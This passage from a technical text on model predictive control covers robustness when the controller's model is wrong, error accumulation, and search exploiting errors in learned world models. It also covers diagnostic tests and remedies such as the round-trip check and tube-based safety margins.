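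Kuntz and Rawlings use the same vehicle to study a wrong model. The controller still plans with x⁺ = x + u and follows the policy −sat(3x/5) worked out earlier, but the vehicle actually moves according to

x⁺ = x + (1 + θ)u.

If θ is 1, every action has twice the predicted effect. If θ is −0.5, it has half the effect, and below −1 the vehicle moves the wrong way. For states within 5/3 of the target, where the action is not at its limit, substituting the policy gives

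x⁺ = (0.4 − 0.6θ)x.

The vehicle converges if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, which means θ lies between −1 and 7/3. The table shows where the vehicle goes from x = 1.

| θ | After 1 step | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 1.30 | 1.69 | 2.19 | 2.69 |
| −1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 1 | −0.20 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
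| 2 | −0.80 | 0.64 | −0.51 | 0.41 |
| 3 | −1.40 | 1.96 | −2.04 | 1.96 |

The controller can therefore underestimate the strength of its actions by a factor of more than three and still reach the target. When θ is above 7/3, it overshoots by more than the distance it had to correct. The overshoot grows until the limit on the action caps it, and the vehicle then swings back and forth without settling. For example, if θ = 3 and the vehicle starts at exactly 2, an action of −1 moves it by −4, to −2, and the next action moves it back to 2.

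Feedback corrects errors in the size of an action's effect because each measurement shows how far the vehicle still has to go, and the next action points in the right direction. The controller acts again if the last action did too little and reverses direction if it did too much. When the sign of the effect is wrong, the measurement is still accurate, but each correction adds to the deviation and increases the correction needed. With θ = −1.5, the vehicle eventually moves 0.5 farther from the target at every step for as long as the controller runs.

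In that case, feedback is worse than no feedback. A controller that carried out its first plan of −0.6 and −0.2 without measuring, and then stopped, would leave the vehicle at 1.4. Comparing predicted with measured movement reveals the problem after one step, since the model predicts a move of −0.6 and the vehicle moves by +0.3. But the controller can benefit from that comparison only if it can change its model or at least stop.

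The tolerance also depends on how often the controller measures. If it carries out both actions of each two-step plan, it applies a total of −0.8x between measurements. Near the target, x then becomes (1 − 0.8(1 + θ))x, which converges only for θ below 1.5 instead of 7/3.

### Less tolerance in an unstable environment

The vehicle stays where it is if the controller does nothing, which makes it easier to stabilize with a wrong model. In an environment that moves away from the target by itself, an action that is too weak can also cause failure. Suppose the true environment is x⁺ = ax + (1 + θ)u, the stage cost is x² + u², and the controller uses the correct a, assumes θ = 0 and has a perfect terminal cost. The range of θ for which the loop converges depends on a.

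| Growth per step without control, a | Lowest θ | Highest θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | 2.24 |
| 2 | −0.38 | 0.85 |
| 10 | −0.09 | 0.11 |

With a = 2, actions that are 40% weaker than predicted are enough to make the state diverge. With a = 10, the controller tolerates an error of only about 10% in either direction. An assessor therefore can't judge whether a model is accurate enough without knowing how quickly the environment moves away from the target when left alone.

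Under optimal control, each linear system with quadratic costs can tolerate some error in its gain, called its margin of stability. But Kuntz and Rawlings cite a 1978 result by the control theorist John Doyle showing that no fixed margin holds for all such systems. Doyle gave examples where arbitrarily small changes to the gain destabilise the loop.

### Reaching the target or only its neighbourhood

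A controller with a wrong model may converge to its target, or it may only come close and stay close. Kuntz and Rawlings call the first "strong" stability and the second "robust" stability. If x(k) is the state after k steps, strong stability means that

|x(k)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, k),

where β grows with the initial distance and shrinks to zero as k increases. Robust stability allows an extra term,

|x(k)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, k) + γ(‖θ‖),

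where ‖θ‖ is the largest error so far and γ is zero only when there is no error.

The vehicle with θ between −1 and 7/3 is strongly stable. The wrong gain matters less as the vehicle approaches the target, because the actions shrink to zero. A constant push does not shrink. If a slope moves the vehicle by +0.3 at every step and the model omits this, then x⁺ = 0.4x + 0.3 near the target, and the vehicle settles at 0.5, where the controller's action of −0.3 only cancels the push.

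Kuntz and Rawlings prove strong stability under the following conditions:

- The target remains a resting point whatever the error, so that with a zero action the state stays there.
- The stage and terminal costs are quadratic and penalise every deviation and every action.
- The environment responds smoothly to small changes in the state and the action. Formally, the derivative of x⁺ with respect to both exists and is continuous.
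- The limits on actions, the terminal set and the terminal cost meet the conditions of the standard theorem.

The state then converges to the target exponentially fast as long as θ, which may vary from step to step, stays below some positive bound. The theorem does not specify the size of this bound. It also leaves out hard limits on the state, because a controller that plans with a wrong model is not guaranteed to respect them.

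The proof again follows the optimal cost. In general, an error of size θ weakens the fall in cost to

V*(x⁺) ≤ V*(x) − c|x|² + σ(|θ|),

where c is a positive constant and σ grows with the error. Far from the target, the fall c|x|² outweighs the error term, but close to the target it becomes too small to do so, and progress stops. Under the conditions above, the error term shrinks as well:

V*(x⁺) ≤ V*(x) − c|x|² + σ(|θ|)·|x|².

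If σ(|θ|) is smaller than c, the cost keeps falling all the way to the target.

The smoothness condition cannot simply be dropped, as a counterexample by the same researchers shows. In it, the next state is the square root of |x + (1 + θ)u|, with the sign of x + (1 + θ)u. The controller's best action near the target is u = −x, which would reach the target in one step if the model were right. With a model error θ, the distance from the target becomes √(|θ|·|x|). For θ = 0.01, a state at a distance of 1 moves to 0.1 and then 0.032, while a state at a distance of 0.0001 moves outwards to 0.001 and then 0.0032. Both distances approach 0.01. The target is still a resting point, but small deviations from it grow because the square root is infinitely steep at zero.

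Engineers can often restore convergence when the error does move the resting point. In offset-free control, the controller adds an unknown constant push to its model and estimates it from the gap between predicted and measured states. On the slope, it would estimate the push as 0.3 and include it in its plans. This leads to strong stability only if the true parameters settle, the resting point depends continuously on them, and the estimates converge. If the slope keeps changing, the vehicle remains some distance from its target.

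### Stability that the smallest disturbance destroys

Every control system fails if the disturbance is large enough, and Rawlings gives the tsunami at the Fukushima nuclear plant as an example. But *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* (Grimm, Tuna and colleagues, 2004) shows that some receding-horizon controllers keep the loop stable when the model is exactly right and lose that stability under arbitrarily small disturbances.

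The same four researchers had described the problem a year earlier in *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control*. In their examples, an allowed plan exists at every step despite the disturbances, but the state still remains far from the target. The examples have hard limits on the state, or a terminal set combined with a short horizon. The problem does not arise for linear systems whose limits form convex sets, meaning that every point on a straight line between two allowed points is also allowed.

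A simplified docking task shows how this can happen. A robot is five metres from a dock and slightly to one side of its centre line. At each step it can move sideways or forward by any distance, but it may move forward only from exactly on the line. The controller minimises the number of steps, so it plans one move sideways and one forward. But if a draught shifts the robot sideways by a thousandth of a millimetre during every move, the robot is still slightly off the line after its sideways move. The best plan is then the same two moves again. This repeats at every step, so the robot never moves forward and stays five metres from the dock.

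The policy is discontinuous at the centre line because any offset, however small, switches it from "forward" to "sideways". The optimal cost also jumps, from one step to two. The 2003 paper emphasises that robustness can be completely absent only when both the policy and the optimal cost have such jumps. Teel, in *Discrete Time Receding Horizon Optimal Control*, also attributes the problem to discontinuous feedback, and adds that some problems with limits on the state can be reformulated to guarantee robust stability. For the robot, it would be enough to accept any position within a millimetre of the line.

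A designer can't always avoid a discontinuous policy. Rawlings discusses a system with two state variables, where an action u adds u to the first variable and u³ to the second. Both changes have the same sign, so the controller needs a negative action when both variables are positive and a positive action when both are negative. A continuous policy would have to choose zero action at some state in between, away from the target, and the system would stay there, so only a discontinuous policy can stabilise it.

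Jumps don't always destroy robustness, however. Allan and colleagues work through an example where

x⁺ = x(5u + 1/(1 + (x − 1)²)),

the action lies between 0 and 1, the horizon is two, and plans must end between −0.5 and 0.5. Without control, a state at x = 1 stays there. The controller can only push it further out, to about 3.41, from where it falls back towards zero by itself. States below about 0.66 get to the terminal set without help. At that point the optimal cost jumps from about 3.3 to about 23, and the first action from 0 to about 0.86.

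This loop still tolerates small disturbances, because the old plan remains usable. Suppose a disturbance leaves the pushed state at 3.36 instead of 3.41. With no further action, the state moves to 0.511, just outside the terminal set, and then to 0.413, which is inside. The shifted plan with its appended safe action is therefore still allowed, and its cost hardly changes.

Allan and colleagues prove that this works in general if the plan has no hard limits on the state and the terminal set consists of all states whose terminal cost is below some threshold. The safe action moves states at the edge of such a set inward, which leaves room for a small disturbance. For a fixed plan, the cost changes continuously with the starting state, even where the cost of the best plan jumps. The shifted plan therefore remains allowed and costs nearly the same as before, and the search can only improve on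 it. The result covers small measurement errors as well as small disturbances, but like the theorem of Kuntz and Rawlings, it gives no practical figure for how small they must be.

This argument fails when the state has hard limits. If a plan passes right beside an obstacle, a small disturbance can shift the rest of the plan into it, and the controller can no longer use that plan as a fallback. Allan and colleagues therefore replace such limits with large penalties. This keeps the planning problem solvable but allows small violations, which matters when the limit is for safety.

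### How prediction errors build up

An error in the first predicted step becomes part of the starting point for the second, and so on. How fast the total grows depends on the environment. Let L be the largest factor by which one step can widen the gap between two states when both receive the same action. If the model adds an error of at most e at each step, the error after N steps is at most

e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(N−1)).

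The table gives this limit for an error of 1 mm per step.

| L | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.1 mm | 6.5 mm | 8.8 mm |
| 1 | 5 mm | 10 mm | 20 mm |
| 1.2 | 7.4 mm | 26 mm | 187 mm |
| 2 | 31 mm | 1 m | 1 km |

If L is below 1, the error never exceeds e/(1 − L), which is 10 mm in the first row. At L = 1, the error grows in proportion to the horizon, and above 1 it grows exponentially.

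A new measurement resets the error in the controller's estimate of the current state to zero, or to the accuracy of the sensor. Errors late in the plan then matter only if they change which action the controller takes next. They do much more damage when the controller carries out several actions before measuring again.

Suppose a controller uses the model x⁺ = 2x + u, but the true growth factor is 2.1. It plans to reach the target, x = 0, in one step with u = −2x and then do nothing. The first action actually leaves the state at 0.1x. If the controller measures the state and replans at every step, the deviation shrinks by a factor of ten each time. If it carries out more of the plan before measuring again, the remaining deviation grows by a factor of 2.1 at every further step.

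| Steps between measurements | Deviation at the next measurement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10x |
| 2 | 0.21x |
| 3 | 0.44x |
| 4 | 0.93x |
| 5 | 1.94x |

With a 5% error in one number, the loop barely converges when it measures every four steps and diverges when it measures every five. LeWM carries out 25 actions between measurements on Push-T. That schedule can work there because a block on a table mostly stays where the controller left it, but it could fail on tasks where deviations grow on their own.

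### What a longer horizon does when the model is wrong

With a correct model, a long enough horizon stabilised the doubling example without a terminal cost. With a wrong model, the extra steps also bring in less accurate predictions. Liu, Shi and De Schutter (2024), in *Certainty-Equivalence Model Predictive Control*, derive bounds that contain both effects. Their controller plans as if its model were correct. It has limits on its actions but none on the state, and its terminal cost is just one more stage cost. They assume that the target stays a resting point whatever the error. They prove that the loop is stable if the horizon N exceeds a minimum and

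ε_N + α_N < 1.

The first term is the shortfall from looking only N steps ahead, and it falls roughly in proportion to 1/N. The second measures the harm from model error. Its growth with the horizon again depends on L:

- If L is below 1, α_N stays bounded however long the horizon is.
- If L equals 1, it grows in proportion to N.
- If L is above 1, it can grow as fast as L^(2N).

To see how the two terms trade off, suppose ε_N = 3/N, L = 1.2, and α_N = 0.001 × 1.2^(2N). These constants are invented for illustration.

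| Horizon N | Short-horizon term | Model-error term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.003 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 1.47 | 1.62 |

The condition fails for a horizon of 3 because the controller doesn't look far enough ahead, and for a horizon of 20 because the predictions are too inaccurate. If the model were correct, the third column would be zero and a longer horizon would always be better.

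Liu and colleagues also bound the ratio of the controller's total cost over an unlimited future to that of an ideal controller that knows the true environment. The same two terms appear in the bound's denominator, 1 − (ε_N + α_N), so the bound grows without limit as the stability condition comes close to failing. Its numerator also grows with the model error, up to a ceiling. Minimising the bound over N gives a suggested horizon.

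These bounds are worst-case limits, and the real loop often does much better. With the terminal cost ½x², the vehicle converges for θ below 3 with a horizon of one, below 2.33 with a horizon of two, and below 2.24 as the horizon becomes unlimited. Its tolerance therefore changes little with the horizon, although α_N grows with the horizon when L = 1, as it does here, which would suggest that longer plans make the vehicle more fragile.

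Liu and colleagues found a similar gap in simulation. They used a system that had two state variables and was built from tanh, a function common in neural networks. They tried horizons of 5 to 30 steps and parameter errors of 0.001 to 0.01. The true cost ratio always stayed well below the bound. It rose in proportion to the error at first and faster beyond about 0.005, as the bound predicts. They therefore recommend using the bounds to judge trends, and the suggested horizon only as a starting point for tuning. A controller that violates the stability condition may still be stable, so an assessor can't reject a design just because it violates the condition.

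Computing the bounds requires a limit on the model's error, along with L and several constants that engineers mostly have to estimate numerically. For a motor of uncertain strength, a data sheet or a few tests can supply this limit. Developers of a learned model seldom have a limit that covers every state and action a plan might include, and the search may select the plans for which the error is largest.

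## Testing whether the search exploits errors in the learned model

A planner carries out the plan that its model predicts will perform best. Some favorable predictions are accurate and others are too optimistic, and the search does not distinguish between them. The chosen plan therefore tends to perform worse than predicted, even if the model is too pessimistic as often as it is too optimistic. In the worst cases, the search chooses an adversarial plan, which succeeds only in the model.

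### The optimizer's curse

When a search picks the plan with the highest score, that score tends to exaggerate the plan's value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. If every candidate plan is equally good, and the errors in the plans' scores are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, then the exaggeration grows, on average, as the search compares more plans.

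| Plans compared | How much better the winner looks than it is |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The last two rows follow from the methods in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The same calculation gives about 3.8 for the 9,000 candidates that LeWM scores in one search on Push-T.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that needs only errors that average zero. Let V be a plan's true value and V̂ its score. If the planner picks plan i and the best plan is b, then V̂(i) ≥ V̂(b) and V(i) ≤ V(b), so

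V̂(i) − V(i) ≥ V̂(b) − V(b).

The right-hand side averages zero because b is the best plan regardless of its score, so the overestimate of the chosen plan averages at least zero.

The curse is weaker when the plans differ greatly in true value, because the planner then usually picks the best plan despite the errors. It is also weaker when plans share their errors. Suppose two plans are equally good, and each plan's score is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75% of the time, and the planner then picks an overrated plan. If both plans have the same error, the chosen plan is overrated only 50% of the time, and its score is right on average.

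The same bias affects anyone who judges a planner by its own predictions. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 *Management Science* papers on data-driven decisions. All but two estimated the benefits with a model fitted to data, a method that makes them look too large. An assessor should instead measure what a plan achieves in the environment.

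### When a larger search makes the plan worse

A plan can turn out worse than the model predicted and still be the best one available. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) splits the highest-scoring candidate's apparent lead over the average candidate into a real part and an error part. With independent normal errors, the real part is the apparent lead times h², the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences. If true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, h² is one half. The highest-scoring of 100 plans then looks 3.5 better than the average plan and is 1.8 better. With 1,000 plans, it looks 4.6 better and is 2.3 better. Searching more plans therefore increases both the overestimate and the true value of the chosen plan.

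Rare, large errors have a different effect. Suppose the candidates' true costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the model predicts 99% of them exactly. For the other 1%, it predicts 0 when the true cost is 10.

| Candidates | Chance that at least one is misjudged | Average true cost of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.1 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.8 |
| 100 | 63% | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 10.0 |

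The first ten candidates help a lot, and after that the search mostly adds chances to find a misjudged plan.

Li and colleagues observed such a decline with LeWM on Cube. They ran every candidate plan from 32 sets in a simulator. When they raised the size of each set from 72 to 288, the share of sets in which the lowest-cost plan worked fell from 37.5% to 6.2%, although every set contained a plan that worked. On average, 4.3 failing plans ranked above the best-ranked working plan in the smaller sets, and 16.9 did in the larger ones. With a better terminal cost, the share fell less, from 28.1% to 18.8%. Li and colleagues don't conclude that every increase in the number of candidates is harmful.

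Overestimating the cost of a bad plan does no harm, because the search discards that plan anyway. You and colleagues call a bad plan with a low predicted cost a "hole" and say that only underestimates matter. Their own bound is less absolute:

D(û) − D(u*) ≤ (D̂(u*) − D(u*)) + depth of the deepest hole.

The term in brackets is the amount by which the model overestimates the best plan's cost, which can make the search discard that plan. You et al. also prove that a linear predictor has no holes, because its predicted cost forms a single bowl. The bottom of the bowl can still be in the wrong place, as it was for the vehicle with the reversed motor.

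### Carrying out the plan after every round

Tian and colleagues measured how often searches with released world models end in adversarial plans. Their clearest case is DINO-WM on Wall, a task where an agent has to reach a goal through a door between two rooms. For each of 148 problems, they ran CEM for its usual 30 rounds of 300 candidates. They saved the plan after every round and ran each one in a simulator from the same starting state.

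The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and to 28% when the search continued to 60. Over the usual 30 rounds, the predicted cost kept falling, while the median true cost rose after round 11. LeWM showed the same pattern more weakly, with success falling from 68% to 64% on Cube and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom, another task with a door between two rooms.

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to a fault in the training data. One unit of action moved the agent two units in the recorded images but only one unit in the stored positions. The model learned both rates and predicted half the true change in position for each action. Validation error, the usual check, looked normal, but the problem showed up when the search chose actions that were too large.

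They also compared the predicted and true costs of 50 candidates from the same round. On average, 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs at round 10, but only 44% did at round 20. The 44% is close to the share h² above, and at that level, choosing plans by predicted cost would still favour those with lower true costs on average. The damage therefore probably comes from a minority of candidates with large errors, which are concentrated among those with the lowest predicted costs.

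### The adversarial-rate test

An assessor can apply the same method to any planner whose environment has a simulator that can return to a chosen state:

1. Collect about 50 problems, each with a starting state and a goal.
2. Run the planner once on each problem with its normal amount of search, and save the plan after every round.
3. Carry out every saved plan from the original starting state.
4. Count the problems that at least one saved plan solves.
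5. Among those, count the problems that the final plan fails.
6. Divide the second count by the first.

On Wall with DINO-WM and CEM, at least one round of the search found a working plan for 122 of the 148 problems. The final plan failed on 64 of those 122, an adversarial rate of 52%. In all 61 cases where Tian and colleagues could compare the working plan with the failed final plan, the final plan had the lower predicted cost.

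They tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had already solved. (JEPA-WM is a third released world model, and Reacher is a task with a simulated arm driven by joint torques.)

| Task and planner | Model | Adversarial rate | Problems lost, out of those solved in some round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, MPPI | DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
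| Wall, CEM | DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Reacher, CEM | LeWM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Wall, MPPI | JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Cube, MPPI | LeWM | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube, CEM | LeWM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| Wall, CEM | JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |

The other six lost at most 8%. DINO-WM with CEM lost nothing on Push-T or on PointMaze, a maze task.

The PointMaze result explains an apparent conflict with earlier work. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, found practically no gap between the predicted and true costs of CEM's plans. They used DINO-WM on PointMaze, where Tian and colleagues found no lost problems either. The finding is correct for PointMaze but doesn't extend to Wall. Agrawal and colleagues did find a large gap for gradient-based planning, which repeatedly adjusts the actions to lower the predicted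 cost.

The adversarial rate leaves out problems that no round solves, so a planner can have a low rate and still fail often. It also counts a problem as lost if one of the thirty plans solved it by luck. On Cube, CEM lost 16% of its solved problems, but its success rate fell only four points from its peak because later rounds solved other problems. An assessor should also report the success rate after each round.

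### Why the model's predictions do not reveal the failure

Tian and colleagues tried to keep the planner from using unusual actions by clipping every candidate action to the range found in the training data. On Wall, this reduced the adversarial rate from 52% to 37%. On Cube, the rate stayed at 16% because only 3% of the actions had been outside the range. The failing plans on Cube combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

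Tian and colleagues also looked for a score that separates failing plans from successful ones, using problems solved in an earlier round. They rated each score by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random successful one, where guessing gives 0.5.

The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the last predicted state to the nearest training example did no better than guessing, because the search had already selected for final states that look like the goal. Other measures of how unusual a prediction looks, and measures of how large or unusual the planned actions were, scored at most 0.63. An assessor who reads only the planner's log therefore can't reliably identify the adversarial plans.

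### The round-trip check

A plan contains more information than its predicted ending, because each planned action should match the movement that the model predicts for it. Tian and colleagues use this to penalise inconsistent plans:

1. Train a small network on recorded data to estimate, from two successive states, which actions led from one to the other.
2. During planning, apply this network to each pair of successive states that the model predicts.
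3. Compare the actions it reads back with the planned ones.
4. Add the mismatch to the plan's predicted cost.

The models in their study predict one state for every five actions, and many sets of five actions connect the same two states. Moving right twice and then waiting three times ends in the same place as waiting first and then moving. The network therefore reads back only the sum of the five actions. For a plan a with predicted cost ĉ(a), the new cost is

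ĉ(a) + λ · r(a),

where r is the mean squared difference between the planned sums and the sums read back. In an invented example with a single block of actions and λ = 0.2, the penalty reverses the choice:

| | Predicted cost | Planned sum | Sum read back | r | New cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 1.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 | 4.20 |
| Plan B | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.25 | 3.05 |

Plan A has the lower predicted cost, but its actions are much larger than its predicted movement would require. When the cost also includes this mismatch, Plan B's is lower.

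On Wall, the check raised the final plan's success rate from 39% to 76% and cut the adversarial rate to 10%, without retraining the model or correcting the data. With MPPI on JEPA-WM, success rose from 56% to 94%. Training the small network took 4.5 minutes for Wall and 15 minutes for Cube, and using it added 0.2% and 3.1% to planning time, respectively.

The check works only if the adversarial plan's predicted movements match its actions less closely than a good plan's do, by enough to outweigh the model's mistaken preference for the adversarial plan. A plan whose predicted movements match its actions will pass even if the model is wrong about what happens next. On Reacher, where adding up torques captures less of the movement, success rose only from 37% to 41%.

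A longer search can also make the check less effective. When Tian and colleagues doubled the number of search rounds on Wall, success with the check fell from 76% to 65%, probably because the search found plans that were consistent but still failed.

The check may hurt planners that don't need it. On Push-T with JEPA-WM, where the adversarial rate was 6%, adding the check lowered success from 67% to 52%. Across the study's fourteen settings, the benefit of the check rose with the adversarial rate (rank correlation 0.85), so it makes sense to run the test first and add the check only if the rate is high.

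### How much feedback repairs

The results so far come from carrying out a single plan without measuring again. On Cube, Tian and colleagues also tested LeWM's standard procedure, in which the controller measures again after the first plan and makes a second.

| | One plan | With replanning |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | 64% | 70% |
| CEM with the round-trip check | 79% | 81% |

Replanning repaired about a sixth of the failures. The check alone helped more than replanning alone. Feedback corrects the next search's starting state, but that search still ranks plans with the same faulty model and can choose another adversarial plan. The first plan may also have made the problem harder, for example by dropping the cube far from its target.

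Feedback was much more effective on Wall, where success rose from 54% after the first plan to 88% after the second. With the check, final success was 89%. But the standard procedure for Wall stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans get worse, so replanning can have a high success rate even when a longer search would go wrong. Neither experiment shows what would happen if the controller measured after every action.

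### Other remedies and what they cost

Tian and colleagues compared several remedies on the same problems, again carrying out one plan without replanning.

| Remedy | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 39% | 64% | 77% | none |
| stopping the search early | 56% | 68% | 77% | test problems for choosing when to stop |
| clipping actions | 52% | 61% | 70% | almost none |
| penalising disagreement among five predictors | 61% | – | – | training four more predictors and running all five |
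| reading back each action separately | 64% | 71% | 78% | one small network |
| round-trip check | 76% | 79% | 81% | one small network |
| retraining on corrected positions | 82% | – | – | finding the fault and retraining |

Searching less is the easiest remedy, and it also saves computation. It can't do better than the best round of the search, which differs between tasks.

**Ensembles and uncertainty penalties.** An ensemble is a set of separately trained models. *World Models* (2026) gives the usual reason for using one, that the models will disagree when a plan leads beyond their training data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives code for a planner that, at every step, subtracts a multiple of the variance among the models' predictions from the plan's score.

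This resembles the correction Smith and Winkler recommend for the optimizer's curse, which pulls each score towards a prior estimate and pulls noisier scores further. Suppose plans are worth 5 on average, with a variance of 4. One plan scores 10 with an error variance of 9, and another scores 8 with an error variance of 1. The corrected scores are 5 + (4/13) × 5 = 6.5 and 5 + (4/5) × 3 = 7.4, so the second plan now ranks higher. If every score were equally noisy, the correction would make the scores more realistic without changing which plan ranks highest.

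The remedy depends on knowing which scores are noisy, and disagreement between models can be a poor indicator of that. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) trained three predictors for DINO-WM on Push-T and compared their disagreement with the true error in the block's position. The rank correlation was 0.56 one step ahead but only 0.22 by the fifteenth step of an imagined plan. When the plans used actions unlike those in the training data, the error after ten steps was 2.6 times as large, but disagreement was only 1.2 times as large. This matters most for planning, because a search tends to find plans with unfamiliar actions.

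Disagreement between models also can't be relied on to reveal a fault they share. When Khan and Šiljak made the floor slippery, the one-step error rose to 2.8 times its usual size while disagreement fell by about a quarter. The predictors shared the fault of making little use of how the block had been moving. The researchers had trained them for only about 5% as many steps as the original model, so better-trained predictors might disagree more or less, but the original also ignored the block's motion.

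A penalty on uncertainty can make a controller less safe. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, tested one on a simulated robot that moved among obstacles and could observe only part of its surroundings. Collisions rose from 26% to 34% because the penalty steered the robot towards predictable places, which were not always safe. Wang reports that such penalties work better in tasks where the controller observes everything and the cost function changes smoothly.

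Wang recommends checking on held-out data whether a signal predicts the bad outcome before adding it to the cost function. Uncertainty predicted collisions with an AUROC of 0.60, while a small network trained on past collisions reached 0.97 and cut the collision rate to 14%.

Uncertainty can still help when it concerns the right quantity. *Reading Uncertainty from Frozen World Models for Visual Planning* (2026) scored plans for lifting a block with heatmaps of where points on the block would end up. The plans CEM selected this way led to a successful grasp more often than those it selected using a single predicted position for each point. The three-model ensemble of Lu and colleagues also helped on Push-T, but only by 2.4 percentage points.

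Clipping limits single actions, while other methods also favour action sequences similar to those in the training data. In *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, Pham and Bera (2026) start the search from a sequence proposed by a network trained on recorded behaviour. They then improve it with gradient steps, use a second network to check whether the predicted ending matches the goal's physical description, and clip the result. Across four tasks, average success with LeWM rose from 77.5% to 94.8%, and planning took 0.08 seconds longer per trial. The gain came from all these steps together, so it doesn't show how much staying close to the data contributed. The method also needs recordings of good behaviour, and it may miss a solution that nobody has demonstrated.

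Li and colleagues instead look for agreement among the candidate plans, because a plan with a very low cost is more likely to be an error if it is isolated than if its neighbours also score well. Their method finds a cluster of low-cost plans with similar first actions and averages them, giving 10% of the weight to the plan with the lowest cost. On a task of carrying a cube to a target and releasing it, the success rate rose by 28 percentage points with 72 candidates and by 18.7 with 288. The method needs no new training, but it requires actions that can sensibly be averaged.

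**Retraining on states the planner visits.** Agrawal and colleagues ran a gradient-based planner, carried out its plans in a simulator, and trained DINO-WM further on the results. The method requires a simulator during training. Success on PointMaze rose from 68% to 88% but didn't change on Push-T or Wall.

They had more success with adversarial training, which needs no simulator. For each recorded step, they made the small change to the features and action that most increased the prediction error, then trained the model to predict the correct outcome from the changed inputs. The success rate of gradient-based planning rose from 76% to 92% on Push-T, from 80% to 96% on Wall, and to 98% on PointMaze. The predicted cost became a smoother function of the actions, with fewer misleading low points. Developers have to choose the size of the changes, because large ones can make planning worse.

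### When more search still helps

More search helps as long as a lower predicted cost usually means a lower true cost. On Wall, this held for the first 11 rounds. It is more likely to hold when the candidate plans differ greatly in true cost, when the model's errors are small or shared by all plans, and when the search has the exact rules of its environment. Leela's tree search has the exact rules of chess, so extra search can mislead it only through errors in its estimates of positions.

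More computation does not compensate for a faulty model. When Tian and colleagues tripled the number of candidates per round, CEM's success rate went from 39% to 45% on Wall, from 64% to 59% on Cube and from 77% to 76% on TwoRoom, with no significant gain on any of them. A developer can choose the number of search rounds by carrying out the plans from each round on test problems and finding where actual success levels off.

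The developer should repeat this test after every change to the model, including changes that reduce prediction error. When Tian and colleagues recalculated some stored statistics in LeWM's model for TwoRoom, its validation error fell from 0.066 to 0.012, but the adversarial rate rose from 7% to 10%.

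## Keeping the controller within safety limits when its model is wrong

A planner checks its limits on predicted states, so a plan that meets every limit in the model can still violate one in reality. Suppose the vehicle with x⁺ = x + u has a wall just beyond x = 1 and must park as close to it as possible. From x = 0.5, the best plan is u = 0.5, which the model predicts will end at exactly 1. If a gust adds 0.1, the vehicle hits the wall. Replacing the hard limit with a large penalty for exceeding it would not change the plan, because the model predicts no overshoot.

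Feedback can often bring a state back to its target after an error, but it can't undo a collision. The designs below leave a margin for error before one happens. Each depends on something engineers have to know in advance.

### Tubes and tightened limits

Suppose the true vehicle follows

x⁺ = x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1,

where w stands for everything the model leaves out. A motor whose strength is uncertain by 10% satisfies this bound, because actions never exceed 1.

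Tube-based control uses the correction from the earlier push example, −0.6 times the gap between the measured position x and the planned position z. With v as the planned action, the plan follows z⁺ = z + v and the controller applies

u = v − 0.6(x − z).

Subtracting the plan from the true motion shows that the deviation e = x − z follows

e⁺ = 0.4e + w.

The deviation starts at zero and can reach 0.1 after one step, 0.14 after two and 0.156 after three. It never exceeds 0.1/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.167. The vehicle therefore stays in a "tube" that extends 0.167 to either side of the plan. To keep x at or below 1, the planner must keep z at or below 0.833. The correction needs up to 0.6 × 0.167 = 0.1 of the available action, so planned actions must stay between −0.9 and 0.9.

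The room that a plan has to leave depends on the correction gain.

| Gain | Largest deviation | Highest planned position | Largest planned action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | grows by 0.1 per step | falls by 0.1 per step | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.167 | 0.833 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

A gain of 1 looks best here, but a higher gain passes more sensor noise to the motor. On harder systems, the deviation often shrinks more slowly. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) describes a tube controller for a two-wheeled inverted pendulum whose deviation bound shrinks by a factor of 0.815 per step. Errors can therefore build up to 5.4 times a single step's error, compared with 1.67 times for the vehicle.

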